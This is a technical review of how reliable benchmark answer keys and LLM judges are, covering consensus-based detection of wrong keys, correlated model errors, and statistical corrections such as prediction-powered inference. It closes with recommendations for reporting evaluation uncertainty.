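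The benchmark's main finding, that models failed to refuse 71.7 per cent of the most covert requests, comes from a condition where the judges and people agreed closely. The 45.4 per cent refusal rate for covert prompts is less certain. Assuming the majority was always right, that rate could be off by as much as 22 points if GPT-5.5's errors all went in one direction, or almost exactly right if they cancelled out. The sample also has only about 12 responses per model in each version, too few to show whether the judge is stricter with some models than others, which could change their ranking.

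Usami and colleagues found an even larger gap in a second study, with 485 items from RewardBench 2. Under the strict instructions, one judge chose the better answer in 79.7 per cent of comparisons, enough to pass their utility test. On questions about following precise instructions, it chose the better answer in 58 of 154 comparisons, or 37.7 per cent, compared with 87.6 per cent on all other questions. Ties counted as failures, so the judge didn't necessarily prefer the worse answer in most of the 154 comparisons. But a developer who wanted to measure instruction-following and relied on the overall result would have chosen this judge because of how it performed on other tasks.

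### When the human labels are the problem

Low agreement between a judge and people may also be due to errors by the people. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, argue that human raters overlook errors in long answers and favour answers that fit their own false beliefs. In their study, 20 graduate students compared pairs of answers, with each pair shown in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 14.5 per cent of easy pairs and 33.2 per cent of hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent model on the full set of questions, was inconsistent for 7.2 per cent of easy pairs and 25.0 per cent of hard ones.

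This result shows that a single person's verdict on a hard pair is a poor standard, since another person would often give a different one. It doesn't show that a person is less consistent than the model, because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people. The human figures therefore include ordinary differences of opinion, while Gemini's compare the model with itself.

Feng and colleagues propose testing judges without human labels. A judge should choose the same answer whichever order the two are shown in, and its choices shouldn't form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the answers have a true ranking, contradictory verdicts can't all be right, so this method can expose a bad judge. But it can't show that a judge is good, because one that always chooses the longer answer would never contradict itself. The researchers also needed labelled data to validate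 the method, since their evidence that consistency tracks accuracy is correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 between judges' inconsistency and their error rates on LLMBar and RewardBench 2.

Asking more people to rate an item usually reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't help when several different ratings are defensible. Usami and colleagues cite work by Guerdan and others (2025) on this problem, known as rating indeterminacy.

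Chen and colleagues seem to have encountered a case of this. Some of their edits made a sentence describe something more precisely, and the annotators had to decide whether this made the claim stronger. In one batch of 46 edits, one annotator thought that 32 did, while the other two almost never thought so. The instructions didn't say how to treat such edits, so a larger panel would only have shown which reading was more popular. The researchers excluded this type of edit from the experiment.

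When people disagree about an item, forcing a single label onto it can make a judge look better than people while giving a false result. Suppose 60 per cent of borrowers would call each library letter courteous and 40 per cent would not. A judge that calls every letter courteous agrees with a randomly chosen borrower 60 per cent of the time, but two borrowers agree with each other only 52 per cent of the time. With enough letters, this judge would pass the basic version of the alternative annotator test. The evaluation would then show every letter as courteous, even though 40 per cent of borrowers would disagree about each one.

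For a quality like courtesy, a developer should therefore check whether the judge predicts the share of people who would give each rating. Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass their test while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, and suggest running the test separately for each group whose views matter.

The amount of the fine is a matter of fact, so the developer can check it without relying on raters to agree. She can take correct letters, change the fine in some and the greeting in others, and see whether the judge's verdict changes only for the letters with the wrong fine. The errors she inserts may be easier to spot than those a model makes, so she also needs to recalculate the fine in a sample of real letters, including plenty of the fluent ones that raters tend to pass without checking.

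## Can agreement between models reveal or replace the correct label?

Checking the answer to a virology question takes an expert, and a benchmark may have thousands of such questions. Researchers therefore use language models to find the answers most worth checking. If many models choose the same answer and the answer key has a different one, either the models share a mistake or the key is wrong.

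Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this signal on MMLU in a preprint dated 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers settled 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in every one. The models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had picked.

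One question asked what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer key listed both as falling. The models all answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase raises consumer spending by as much as it lowers net exports.

### Precision and coverage

Precision, the share of flagged keys that really are wrong, was between 91 per cent (63 of 69) and 100 per cent, depending on the six unresolved questions. Coverage, the share of wrong keys that the signal flags, was much lower. The expert review by Gema and colleagues had already corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions. The twelve models unanimously contradicted only 34 of those 85 wrong keys, so coverage was 40 per cent.

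These numbers also give a rough estimate of how many wrong keys remain. If the signal catches 40 per cent of all errors in the set, its 63 confirmed errors imply a total of about 158. The expert review found 85 and the models found another 29, which leaves about 44 undetected. The true number could easily be higher, because the errors that experts found are probably also easier for models to detect.

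Requiring all twelve models to agree may explain much of the low coverage. If each model independently gave the right answer to 93 per cent of the questions with wrong keys, all twelve would do so on only 42 per cent of them. Requiring only ten to agree would raise this to 95 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because models' answers aren't independent, and a looser rule would also flag more correct keys.

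Memorisation can hide errors as well, because a single model that has memorised a wrong key is enough to break the unanimity. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested models on medical benchmarks and found that the strongest could reconstruct about one question in four from its answer options alone. They caution that a model might sometimes infer a question from distinctive options, but many of these questions were probably in the models' training data.

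The 69 disputed questions can't have affected how the twelve models ranked against each other, because all twelve were marked wrong on every one. Correcting the 61 keys would add about 1.1 points to each model's score. It could still change the rank of a model outside the group if that model had given some of the wrong answers in the key.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

The older *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a similar pattern with more models, examining 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option, which differed from the key. In six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But the labelled answer was right for most of the 160, so every model failing a question is much weaker evidence against the key than near-unanimous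 agreement on one alternative.

Agreement between models would be a very strong signal of the correct label if the models erred independently, since twelve independent mistakes would rarely land on the same option. But their errors are not independent. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) studied three small models on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two of the models were wrong on the same question, they chose the same wrong option in 64 to 74 per cent of cases. When the researchers shuffled the answers between questions, the figure was 26 to 27 per cent.

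Some of that overlap may come from errors in the answer key. If two models correctly answer a question whose key is wrong, the calculation records them as choosing the same wrong option. Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 questions on which every readable answer was the same and contradicted the key, and they call these "candidates" until people have reviewed them. An earlier version of their program hid most of these conflicts because it sometimes filled in a model's answer from the key, which reduced the count from 134 to 12.

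Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the model that audited verdicts with one from Google's Gemma family, but the audited verdicts were no more independent of a separate judge's. When the audited verdict and the judge's verdict were both wrong, they matched about three times in five, compared with one in three for independent guesses. The twelve models in the MMLU study came from only three companies, so they probably provided far fewer than twelve independent opinions.

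Repeated answers from one model are even less independent. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and the agreed answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4 per cent). On the much harder MedXpertQA, 79.0 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong.

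These results seem to contradict the one from MMLU, partly because the studies define "wrong" differently. Wang and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the key. By that rule, all 69 disputes on MMLU would have counted as unanimous mistakes by the models, although the models were right in at least 61. Some of the 100 mistakes on MedQA may therefore be errors in the key. Such errors are unlikely to explain most of the result on MedXpertQA, where the system's overall accuracy was close to guessing.

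### Why the same signal can be right 91 or 17 per cent of the time

When models unanimously contradict a key, the probability that the key is wrong depends on how many wrong keys there were to begin with and how often the models share a mistake. Suppose a panel of models checks 1,000 questions and always catches 40 per cent of the wrong keys:

| Benchmark | Wrong keys | Wrong keys flagged | Correct keys flagged | Precision |
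|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, careful key | 50 | 20 | 2 | 91% |
| Hard questions, careful key | 50 | 20 | 95 | 17% |
| Hard questions, careless key | 300 | 120 | 70 | 63% |

On easy questions with correct keys, the models share a mistake only 0.2 per cent of the time. On hard questions with correct keys, they do so 10 per cent of the time, so most of the flagged keys are correct. Precision rises again when the keys are written carelessly, because more of them are wrong.

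MMLU is close to the most favourable case, because its questions are easy for current models and many of its errors are copying mistakes, which a capable model can often spot. A benchmark written by specialists to defeat models is closer to the second row. An automatic check would be most useful for that kind of benchmark, since experts are hardest to find for such questions.

How often unanimous answers are wrong also depends on the model. When Wang and colleagues used HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which is trained for medical reasoning, only 6.2 per cent of its unanimous answers on MedQA were wrong, less than half Qwen's rate. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested a range of models on 1,700 questions, asking each question eight times. When a model gave the same answer all eight times, that answer was correct in about 30 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the model. GPT-6.1-sol,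 a more recent model, gave the same answer every time on 80.9 per cent of the questions, and about a fifth of those answers were wrong.

The type of question can matter even within one benchmark. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, each answered by ten people. It calls an official answer disputed if few of the ten gave it. Among the questions that every model failed, the official answer was disputed for 1 per cent of yes-or-no questions, 52 per cent of questions asking for a number, and 79 per cent of the rest, which mostly have open answers. On a yes-or-no question, models that are wrong must all give the same answer, so their agreement adds nothing to the fact that they all failed. Degtiarev and colleagues similarly advise against using their method on yes-or-no benchmarks.

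Selecting questions that models fail can collect bad labels, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam, but it doesn't always. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found fewer disputed answers in AdVQA, a benchmark that kept questions because they had fooled models, than in VQA v2, although it had predicted more.

### Models that agree with each other more than with people

The disputes so far have each had one correct answer that an expert could in principle establish. When the label is a judgement, agreement between models can be even more misleading, because the models may all read the instructions in a way that people don't.

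In *ReviewMap* (2026), five people, a panel of open-weight models and a panel of leading commercial models labelled 470 comments from scientific peer reviews. The two panels agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.836, but with the combined human labels at only 0.633 and 0.686. Each panel applied one category 75 times, while the people applied it 51 times. An evaluator who used one panel to check the other would have seen strong agreement and missed that both applied the category too often.

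Errors by the models don't account for all of the lower agreement with people, because the people often disagreed among themselves, with an average kappa of 0.555 between pairs. The panels matched the people about 97 per cent of the time on the 352 comments that all five people labelled alike, but matched the human majority only 70 to 75 per cent of the time on the 118 contested comments. The panels were therefore good substitutes for people on clear cases, but their agreement with each other is little evidence of who was right on the rest.

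Shared mistakes also limit what a panel can gain by voting. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) used three models to mark short answers, and classed each mark as a pass or a fail. Individually, the models made 154, 159 and 169 errors. Combining their marks produced 156 errors, two more than the best model alone. All three models were wrong in 89 cases, more than half of those 156. A teacher who reviewed only the answers on which the models disagreed would miss those 89.

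### When a second model checks the first

A second model's review can look like independent confirmation of the first model's flags. Suppose one model checks 600 medical answer keys and flags 100 as wrong, and a second model reviews these flags and upholds 92. The first model also checks 60 control questions, whose keys clinicians have confirmed, and flags none.

The 92 per cent measures only agreement between two models. It isn't equivalent to the similar-looking precision that Yue and Vance found on MMLU, where people settled the disputes. The precision of the medical flags is unknown until clinicians check them. If both models learned the same outdated treatment guideline, the second would uphold the first one's mistake. The controls are reassuring, since a model that flagged keys indiscriminately would have flagged some of them. But even with none of the 60 controls flagged, the false-flag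 rate could be up to about 5 per cent, and it could be higher on harder questions.

If the models' ranking stayed the same after the flagged questions were removed, that wouldn't show the flags were right, because removing a few questions rarely reorders models whose scores are far apart. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models on 3,076 medical questions. Ninety-two questions would be only 3 per cent of that set, and the models' scores on MedQA alone ranged from 67.5 to 94.7 per cent.

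Corrections to a benchmark can matter more when scores are bunched near the ceiling. Stanford AI Lab reports that after researchers revised GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second among the models compared.

### When the consensus becomes the key

Suppose the maintainers of a benchmark replace every key that their panel of models unanimously contradicts. In the second row of the table above, the panel contradicts 115 keys, of which 20 are wrong and 95 are correct. Replacing all 115 with the panel's answers fixes the 20 and breaks the 95, so the number of wrong keys rises from 50 to 125.

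The replacement also gives every model on the panel 115 extra marks, because each gave the new "correct" answers. A panel model might score 770 on the other 885 questions, while a new model that answers all 1,000 questions correctly would score 855 on them, because 30 of their keys are still wrong.

| What the maintainers do with the 115 disputed keys | Panel model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 77.0% | 95.0% |
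| Correct only the 20 that are wrong | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| Delete all 115 questions | 87.0% | 96.6% |
| Adopt the panel's answers | 88.5% | 87.5% |

After the replacement, the panel model scores higher than a model that never makes a mistake. The benchmark now partly measures how closely a model resembles the ones that checked the key. Deleting the questions instead keeps the order right but nearly halves the gap, because the new model was right and the whole panel was wrong on 95 of them.

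The damage would then be hard to detect. If the maintainers repeated the audit with the same panel, they would find nothing wrong with the 115 new keys. Newer models might still give different answers, but their developers would have reason to train them to match the keys. In the library example, suppose the original key, £1.80, is correct and every panel model wrongly charges for Sundays. The maintainers change the key to £2.20, and a better model loses the mark for answering £1.80. Its developer then adds training examples until it charges for Sundays too, so at the next audit it also gives the wrong answer.

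This hazard is theoretical, and the studies described here don't document a benchmark that has gone through the whole cycle, but parts of the cycle already exist in milder forms. *Silent Arbitration* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, compared five judges on 120 responses. It used DeepSeek-v3.2 as the main judge because that model was close to the centre of the panel and agreed with the majority of the other judges on 84 per cent of items. This rule excludes erratic judges, but would also count against a judge that detected something the others had missed. The study repeated the scoring with another judge and found a similar overall pattern, but this check wouldn't reveal a mistake common to both judges.

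*FutureBench* (2026), which tests whether models adopt false information from documents, validated its judge only against other model judges. The risk is lower there because the judge is given both the true answer and the false one, and mostly has to recognise which one a response contains. Agreement was 99.5 per cent on responses the main judge had classed as adopting the false answer. In a smaller check, agreement was 80 per cent on responses classed as wrong in some other way, where the judge had no answer to match.

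### How to keep the signal and break the loop

The simplest safeguard is to use models to choose which answer keys people check, and to leave any corrections to people. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for a set of statistics exams. The researchers flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, then compared the key with the original exam materials. They confirmed and corrected two errors. The other flagged questions were difficult, depended on an image or referred to another question that the model wasn't given. Adopting the models' answers would have put new errors into the key. OpenAI's agent-assisted audit of SWE-Bench Pro also left the final decision to a researcher.

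The reviewer who decides between the answers needs evidence that doesn't come from the models, such as the current clinical guideline for a medical question or the calculation for a sum. It also helps if the reviewer answers the question before seeing either candidate answer. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the maintainers can exclude the question from the score and publish the reason, which does less harm than guessing which answer is right.

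*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) presents an index of how far AI could affect different occupations. Its researchers asked three models and four people to judge tasks where the index's label differed from an older benchmark's. They disclosed the exercise but declined to report the outcome as evidence, partly because the models shared the index's grading rubric, so their support might only show what a 2026 model would say under that rubric. They suggest that a better comparison would sample disputed tasks at random, show the two labels in both orders and use annotators who have worked in the occupations concerned.

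Researchers can also test a consensus against opposing evidence. Wang and colleagues had their model search for documents that contradicted its unanimous answer, then answer again with those documents provided. Across three benchmarks, this overturned 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of correct ones. On MedQA, with neutral instructions, it overturned 12 of the 100 wrong answers and about 23 of the 646 correct ones (3.6 per cent), so most of the overturned answers had been right. The test can help a reviewer decide which answers to check first, but it can't determine the correct label.

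None of these steps finds the errors that the models don't flag. To find those, someone has to check a random sample of the unflagged questions. In the MMLU study, the rough estimate of 158 wrong keys would leave about 95 among the 5,337 unflagged questions, or 1.8 per cent, so a reviewer would have to check about 300 of them to find five. This is slow compared with reviewing the 69 flagged questions, 63 of which had wrong keys. But without such a sample, maintainers can't know what share of the wrong keys the models flag, and may take a lack of flags as proof that the key is sound.

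Finally, maintainers can keep the old answer key and publish scores under both versions, with the flagged questions reported separately. If the models that took part in the audit gain more from the new key than other models do, some of the corrections may be those models' own mistakes. They would also gain from valid corrections, so this comparison can't prove that the corrections are wrong, but it identifies the changes that most need an independent check.

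## How far can a few trusted labels correct many cheap ones?

Independent checks take time, so an evaluator may have careful, trusted labels for a few hundred outputs and only a judge's verdicts for thousands more. The evaluator can use the trusted labels to see how often the judge is wrong and correct the score accordingly.

The simplest correction runs the observed-score formula backwards:

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{false-pass}}{1 - \text{false-fail} - \text{false-pass}}.$$

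Model Y, which outscored the better model X in an earlier example, had an observed score of 71.2 per cent, a false-fail rate of 5 per cent and a false-pass rate of 25 per cent. Its corrected score is (0.712 − 0.25) / 0.70, or 66 per cent, which is its true pass rate. For X, (0.695 − 0.10) / 0.85 gives 70 per cent, so the corrected scores rank the two models correctly. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

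### Uncertainty in the error rates

In practice the evaluator has to estimate the two error rates. Suppose she has the judge's verdicts on 10,000 of Y's outputs, and both verdicts and trusted labels for another 200 chosen at random. Of the 200, 132 are correct and 68 are wrong. The judge failed 7 of the correct ones and passed 17 of the wrong ones. With these rates, the formula gives an estimate of 66.3 per cent for Y's accuracy.

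*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance of this estimate. With $o$ for the observed score, $t$ for the corrected score, $a$ for the false-pass rate and $b$ for the false-fail rate, it is

$$\frac{1}{(1-a-b)^2}\left[\frac{o(1-o)}{n} + \frac{(1-t)^2\,a(1-a)}{m_{\text{wrong}}} + \frac{t^2\,b(1-b)}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of cheap labels and the two $m$s are the numbers of trusted labels on wrong and correct outputs. Only the first term in the brackets shrinks as the judge grades more outputs. An evaluator who used that term alone would report a 95 per cent interval from 65.0 to 67.6. With all three terms, and ignoring a small-sample adjustment, it runs from 60.0 to 72.6, almost five times as wide. Having the judge grade a million more outputs would barely change it.

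The 200 trusted labels alone would give 66 per cent, with an interval from 59.4 to 72.6, so the 10,000 judge verdicts have added almost nothing. This is because the formula uses the trusted labels only to estimate error rates, and leaves out the direct evidence that 132 of the 200 outputs were correct.

With a less accurate judge, the correction can be worse than not using the judge. In one of the same paper's examples, the judge has a false-pass rate of 30 per cent and a false-fail rate of 10 per cent, and about 200 trusted labels bring the width of the interval below 10 points. But the observed score there is 30 per cent, which implies a true score of about zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. At an observed score of 50 per cent, by the variance formula, that width requires nearly 900 trusted labels if half are on correct outputs, or about 700 with the best split. Labelling about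 340 random outputs and ignoring the judge would be just as precise.

### Adding the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, makes better use of the trusted sample. It averages the judge's verdicts over the many cheaply labelled outputs, then adds the average of the trusted label minus the judge's verdict over the trusted sample.

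The judge passed 71.2 per cent of Y's 10,000 outputs. In the trusted sample it was too harsh 7 times and too generous 17 times, an average error of (7 − 17) / 200, or −5 points. The estimate is therefore 66.2 per cent. Its variance is

$$\frac{\text{variance of verdicts}}{10{,}000} + \frac{\text{variance of errors}}{200} = \frac{0.205}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.1175}{200} \approx 0.00061,$$

which gives a standard error of 2.5 points. The interval is narrower than before because the judge was right on 176 of the 200 outputs, so its errors vary less than the labels themselves, whose variance is 0.224.

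A poor judge's errors can vary more than the labels do. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, usually between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. The best weight here is about 0.75.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 71.2% | 70.3–72.1% |
| 200 trusted labels alone | 66.0% | 59.4–72.6% |
| Inverted formula | 66.3% | 60.0–72.6% |
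| Prediction-powered inference | 66.2% | 61.4–71.0% |
| The same, with the best weight | 66.1% | 61.6–70.7% |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, but it is the only interval that does not contain the true value of 66 per cent. Matching the last row with trusted labels alone would take about 420 of them, so adding the judge has roughly the same effect as doubling the 200 trusted labels.

All of these corrections depend on the trusted labels being right. If the careful readers of the library letters also failed to redo the sum, the corrected score would accurately estimate how many letters such readers approve.

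### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much any method of this kind can save. They consider every estimator that uses only the pass-or-fail labels and is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels, one trusted label with the judge's help is worth at most

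$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

trusted labels without it. PPI++ with the best weight comes as close to this limit as any unbiased method can.

Their main theorem applies when the judge agrees with the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model being graded is right. In that case $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half, so the judge can't cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, however many outputs it grades.

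If a model is right on 90 of 100 outputs and the judge's verdicts on them are also right 90 times, the judge makes as many mistakes as the model. Measuring the judge's error rate therefore takes about as much work as measuring the model's.

The most helpful judge with this accuracy would fail all ten wrong outputs and ten correct ones. Every output it passed would be correct, but only trusted labels could separate the correct outputs from the wrong ones among those it failed. With this judge, 100 trusted labels would give an estimate as precise as 180 would alone. If the judge instead had an error rate of 10 per cent on both correct and wrong outputs, the equivalent figure would be 164.

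Model Y's judge slightly exceeds the limit because it correctly grades 88 per cent of the outputs of a model that is right only 66 per cent of the time. If the same judge, with the same error rates, graded a new model that is right 95 per cent of the time, the judge's accuracy would rise to 94 per cent. But it would be less useful, because a trusted label would be worth only 1.4 labels instead of 2.2.

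Dorner and colleagues tested how far judges reduce the number of trusted labels needed in practice. On MMLU, they replaced the answer key with answers from GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3 70B and calculated the largest possible reduction for each model graded. It was less than a factor of two, often much less, except when these judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was also less than a factor of two for all six models that GPT-4 graded on MT-Bench. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its single chosen answer increased the reduction, but not beyond a factor of two when the graded model was stronger than the judge. The theorem doesn't depend on these particular models, which are now old.

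Without any correction, grading stronger models with a weaker one can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers are used as the answer key. Two newer models also get those 800 right. On the 200 the judge gets wrong, one model is right on 50 and the other on 150. The weaker model agrees with the judge on 950 questions and the stronger one on 850, because each correct answer on those 200 counts as a mistake. For a model that is right wherever the judge is right, as both are here, even the best correction makes 100 trusted labels no more useful than about 112 trusted labels alone.

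When Llama 3 70B judged ten leading models on MMLU, it badly scrambled their order, even though 79 per cent of its answers were accurate. An artificial judge that was right only 60 per cent of the time kept the order almost intact, because its mistakes were random and didn't depend on which model it was grading.

The limit is looser when checking an output is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, the maximum becomes $2/\varepsilon$, so a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could in principle make each trusted label worth up to 20. A judge with a program that calculates library fines might manage this for the sums in the letters, but probably not for their clarity.

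Halving the number of labels is still a substantial saving for a benchmark that needs experts. But a developer who replaces 1,000 expert labels on a new frontier model with 50 and a judge's labels is unlikely to get the same precision.

### Accepting some bias and choosing what to label

Methods that accept a small bias avoid this limit. Shen and colleagues estimate the model's score and the judge's two error rates together, but restrict each error rate to a range that is plausible given the trusted labels. When trusted labels are scarce, this keeps the method from choosing unlikely error rates.

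On real data, their method reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, by up to about 9 per cent compared with existing methods. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately raised the reduction to as much as about 30 per cent, roughly what 40 per cent more trusted labels would achieve. However, the main tests used a strong judge to grade a much weaker model, such as Llama 3.3 70B grading Alpaca 7B, so they don't show how well the method works when the model is as good as its judge.

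The risk is that the range is wrong. Shen and colleagues prove that if an evaluator fixes the error rates at incorrect values, some bias remains however many labels she adds. For a model that is usually right, an error in the assumed false-fail rate biases the corrected score much more than an equal error in the false-pass rate. Suppose the true pass rate is 95 per cent and the judge again has a false-fail rate of 5 per cent and a false-pass rate of 25 per cent. Assuming a false-fail rate of 3 per cent in the inverted formula lowers the corrected score from 95 to 92.4 per cent, whereas assuming a false-pass rate of 23 per cent raises it only to 95.1 per cent.

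Evaluators may also need fewer human labels if they choose carefully which outputs people check. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) have several other models rate every output and measure how well the judge's ratings correlate with theirs. They then draw 20 random subsets and send people the one whose correlation is closest to that of the full set. The idea is that if a subset is typical of how the judge compares with other models, it may also be typical of how the judge compares with people.

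The method's average error was 18.7 per cent lower than with random subsets across 75 combinations of judge, dataset and quality being rated, using between 5 and 50 human labels. It needed 32.5 per cent fewer labels to reach a given accuracy. But it beat random selection in only 53.8 per cent of single trials, and with 50 labels it did slightly worse than random selection on some measures. An evaluator who uses it once can expect a modest advantage at best.

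Metric Match is also narrower in scope than the other methods. It estimates how closely a judge's ratings follow people's, not the error rates needed to correct a score. Unell and colleagues warn against confusing this estimate with accuracy. If the models and the judge share a blind spot, a subset that looks typical to them may contain too few of the outputs on which people would disagree.

### When a correction expires

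Labelling a separate trusted sample for every model is expensive, so evaluators may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. Correcting Y's score with the rates measured on X would give (0.712 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 72 per cent. Y would then appear to beat X by 2 points, slightly more than before the correction.

Fiedler shows why reusing one model's error rates for another is especially risky with a poor judge. The correction formula divides by 1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate, which magnifies any mistake in those rates. On the MMLU-Pro biology questions, this divisor was 0.38 for Mistral Large's verdicts on Qwen but only 0.09 for its verdicts on Gemma. Dividing by 0.09 turns an error of 1 point into one of about 11. The confidence interval for Gemma's divisor included zero, so the verdicts may have contained no information about which of Gemma's answers were right. In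 one simulation, sharing error rates between two models eventually made the comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected.

Fiedler recommends reporting each model's divisor with a confidence interval and checking whether the difference between the divisors could be zero. This requires some trusted labels for both models, which reduces the saving. Passing the check doesn't prove the divisors are equal. In mathematics, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the divisors were 0.64 and 0.67, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.14 to 0.08.

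Prediction-powered inference can fail on a new model even if the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge's average error on Y (true score minus observed score) was about −5 points because Y produced many wrong outputs, some of which the judge passed. For a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same error rates give an observed score of 91.5 per cent, so the average error is +3.5 points. Reusing the old −5 would lower the estimate to 86.5 per cent, while the inverted formula would give the correct 95. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* prefers the inverted formula for this reason, though its argument depends on the two error rates staying the same.

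Optimisation changes the judge's error rates, so a correction that was accurate before training can fail afterwards. In the earlier library example, training raised the share of correct letters from 75 to 85 per cent and the score from 80 to 100, while the judge's false-pass rate rose from 20 to 100 per cent. Before training, the inverted formula correctly gives (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 75 per cent. After training, the formula with the old error rates gives (1.00 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 100 per cent, and applying the old average error of −5 points gives 95 per cent. The first estimate misses all the wrong letters that remain, and the second misses two-thirds of them.

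A new random sample of 200 letters would contain about 30 wrong ones, all of which the judge had passed, so the evaluator would see immediately that the old correction no longer applied. She couldn't replace it with a new inverted formula, because the judge now passes everything and the divisor would be zero. Only the trusted labels still contain information about the score.

The evaluator therefore needs new trusted labels for each system after its developer has finished optimising it. She also has to keep them from the developer, who could otherwise select versions that happen to do well on the trusted sample.

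### How many labels to check

One audit of an answer key can be used for every model, because the key's errors stay the same until someone edits it. If the audit finds no errors in 100 random entries, the key's error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. For $n$ entries with no errors, the upper limit is about $3/n$, so lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 entries.

Estimating an error rate takes more labels. If about 5 per cent of entries are wrong and the auditor wants to know the rate to within 2 points, she needs

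$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 456.$$

Halving the margin from 2 points to 1 raises the required sample to about 1,825 items. Small benchmarks need fewer because the sample covers a larger share of the benchmark. For a benchmark with 500 items, about 240 would be enough at the 2-point margin. The sample has to be random in every case.

Measuring a judge's false-pass rate is harder because only wrong outputs count towards it, and finding enough of them takes more checking as the model improves. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, 456 random outputs include only about 23 wrong ones. A false-pass rate of 25 per cent estimated from those 23 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 290 wrong outputs, and finding them at random would mean checking around 5,800 outputs.

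The cost depends mostly on who does the checking. In their medical example, Unell and colleagues assume that an expert costs $500 an hour and needs five minutes per label. At that rate, 456 labels would cost $19,000. A clerk paid $20 an hour could check the same number of library fines at the same pace for $760. The larger sum is hard to justify for a small research benchmark, but not for one that determines whether a company releases a medical system. A team that can't afford this can still check 100 entries and report how much uncertainty remains.

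### What to publish with a score

Few benchmarks report even the random error. *Measuring what Matters* found that only 16.0 per cent of the 2018 to 2024 articles it covered used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 17.1 per cent of the articles, language-model judges did at least part of the scoring. Of all the articles, 53.4 per cent offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was said to measure, but that evidence could be an argument that the tasks were realistic, which does not show whether the labels were right.

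These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same article, their average agreement, measured with a variant of kappa, was 0.52. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies had released without peer review, and practice may have changed since 2024. But even if the true share of benchmarks with statistical tests were twice as high, most would still report scores without any estimate of uncertainty.

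The review ends with eight recommendations, several of them about labels, and a checklist for developers. It recommends that developers check the quality of every item, validate any program that extracts answers from a model's output, and publish uncertainty estimates for the main scores. They should also report how subjective ratings vary instead of reducing them to one number.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes a simpler rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with the results of any manual review, a list of requirements that the tests check but the instructions omit, the steps taken against contamination, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for that part.

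Ganhotra's main example is the pair of SWE-bench audits that led OpenAI to abandon two benchmarks in five months. OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else could check the verdicts or calculate a score without the faulty tasks. Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1 per cent on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5 per cent for the previous model, but didn't disclose how it had built or checked the benchmark. Readers can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain reflects better code or better guesses about the tests.

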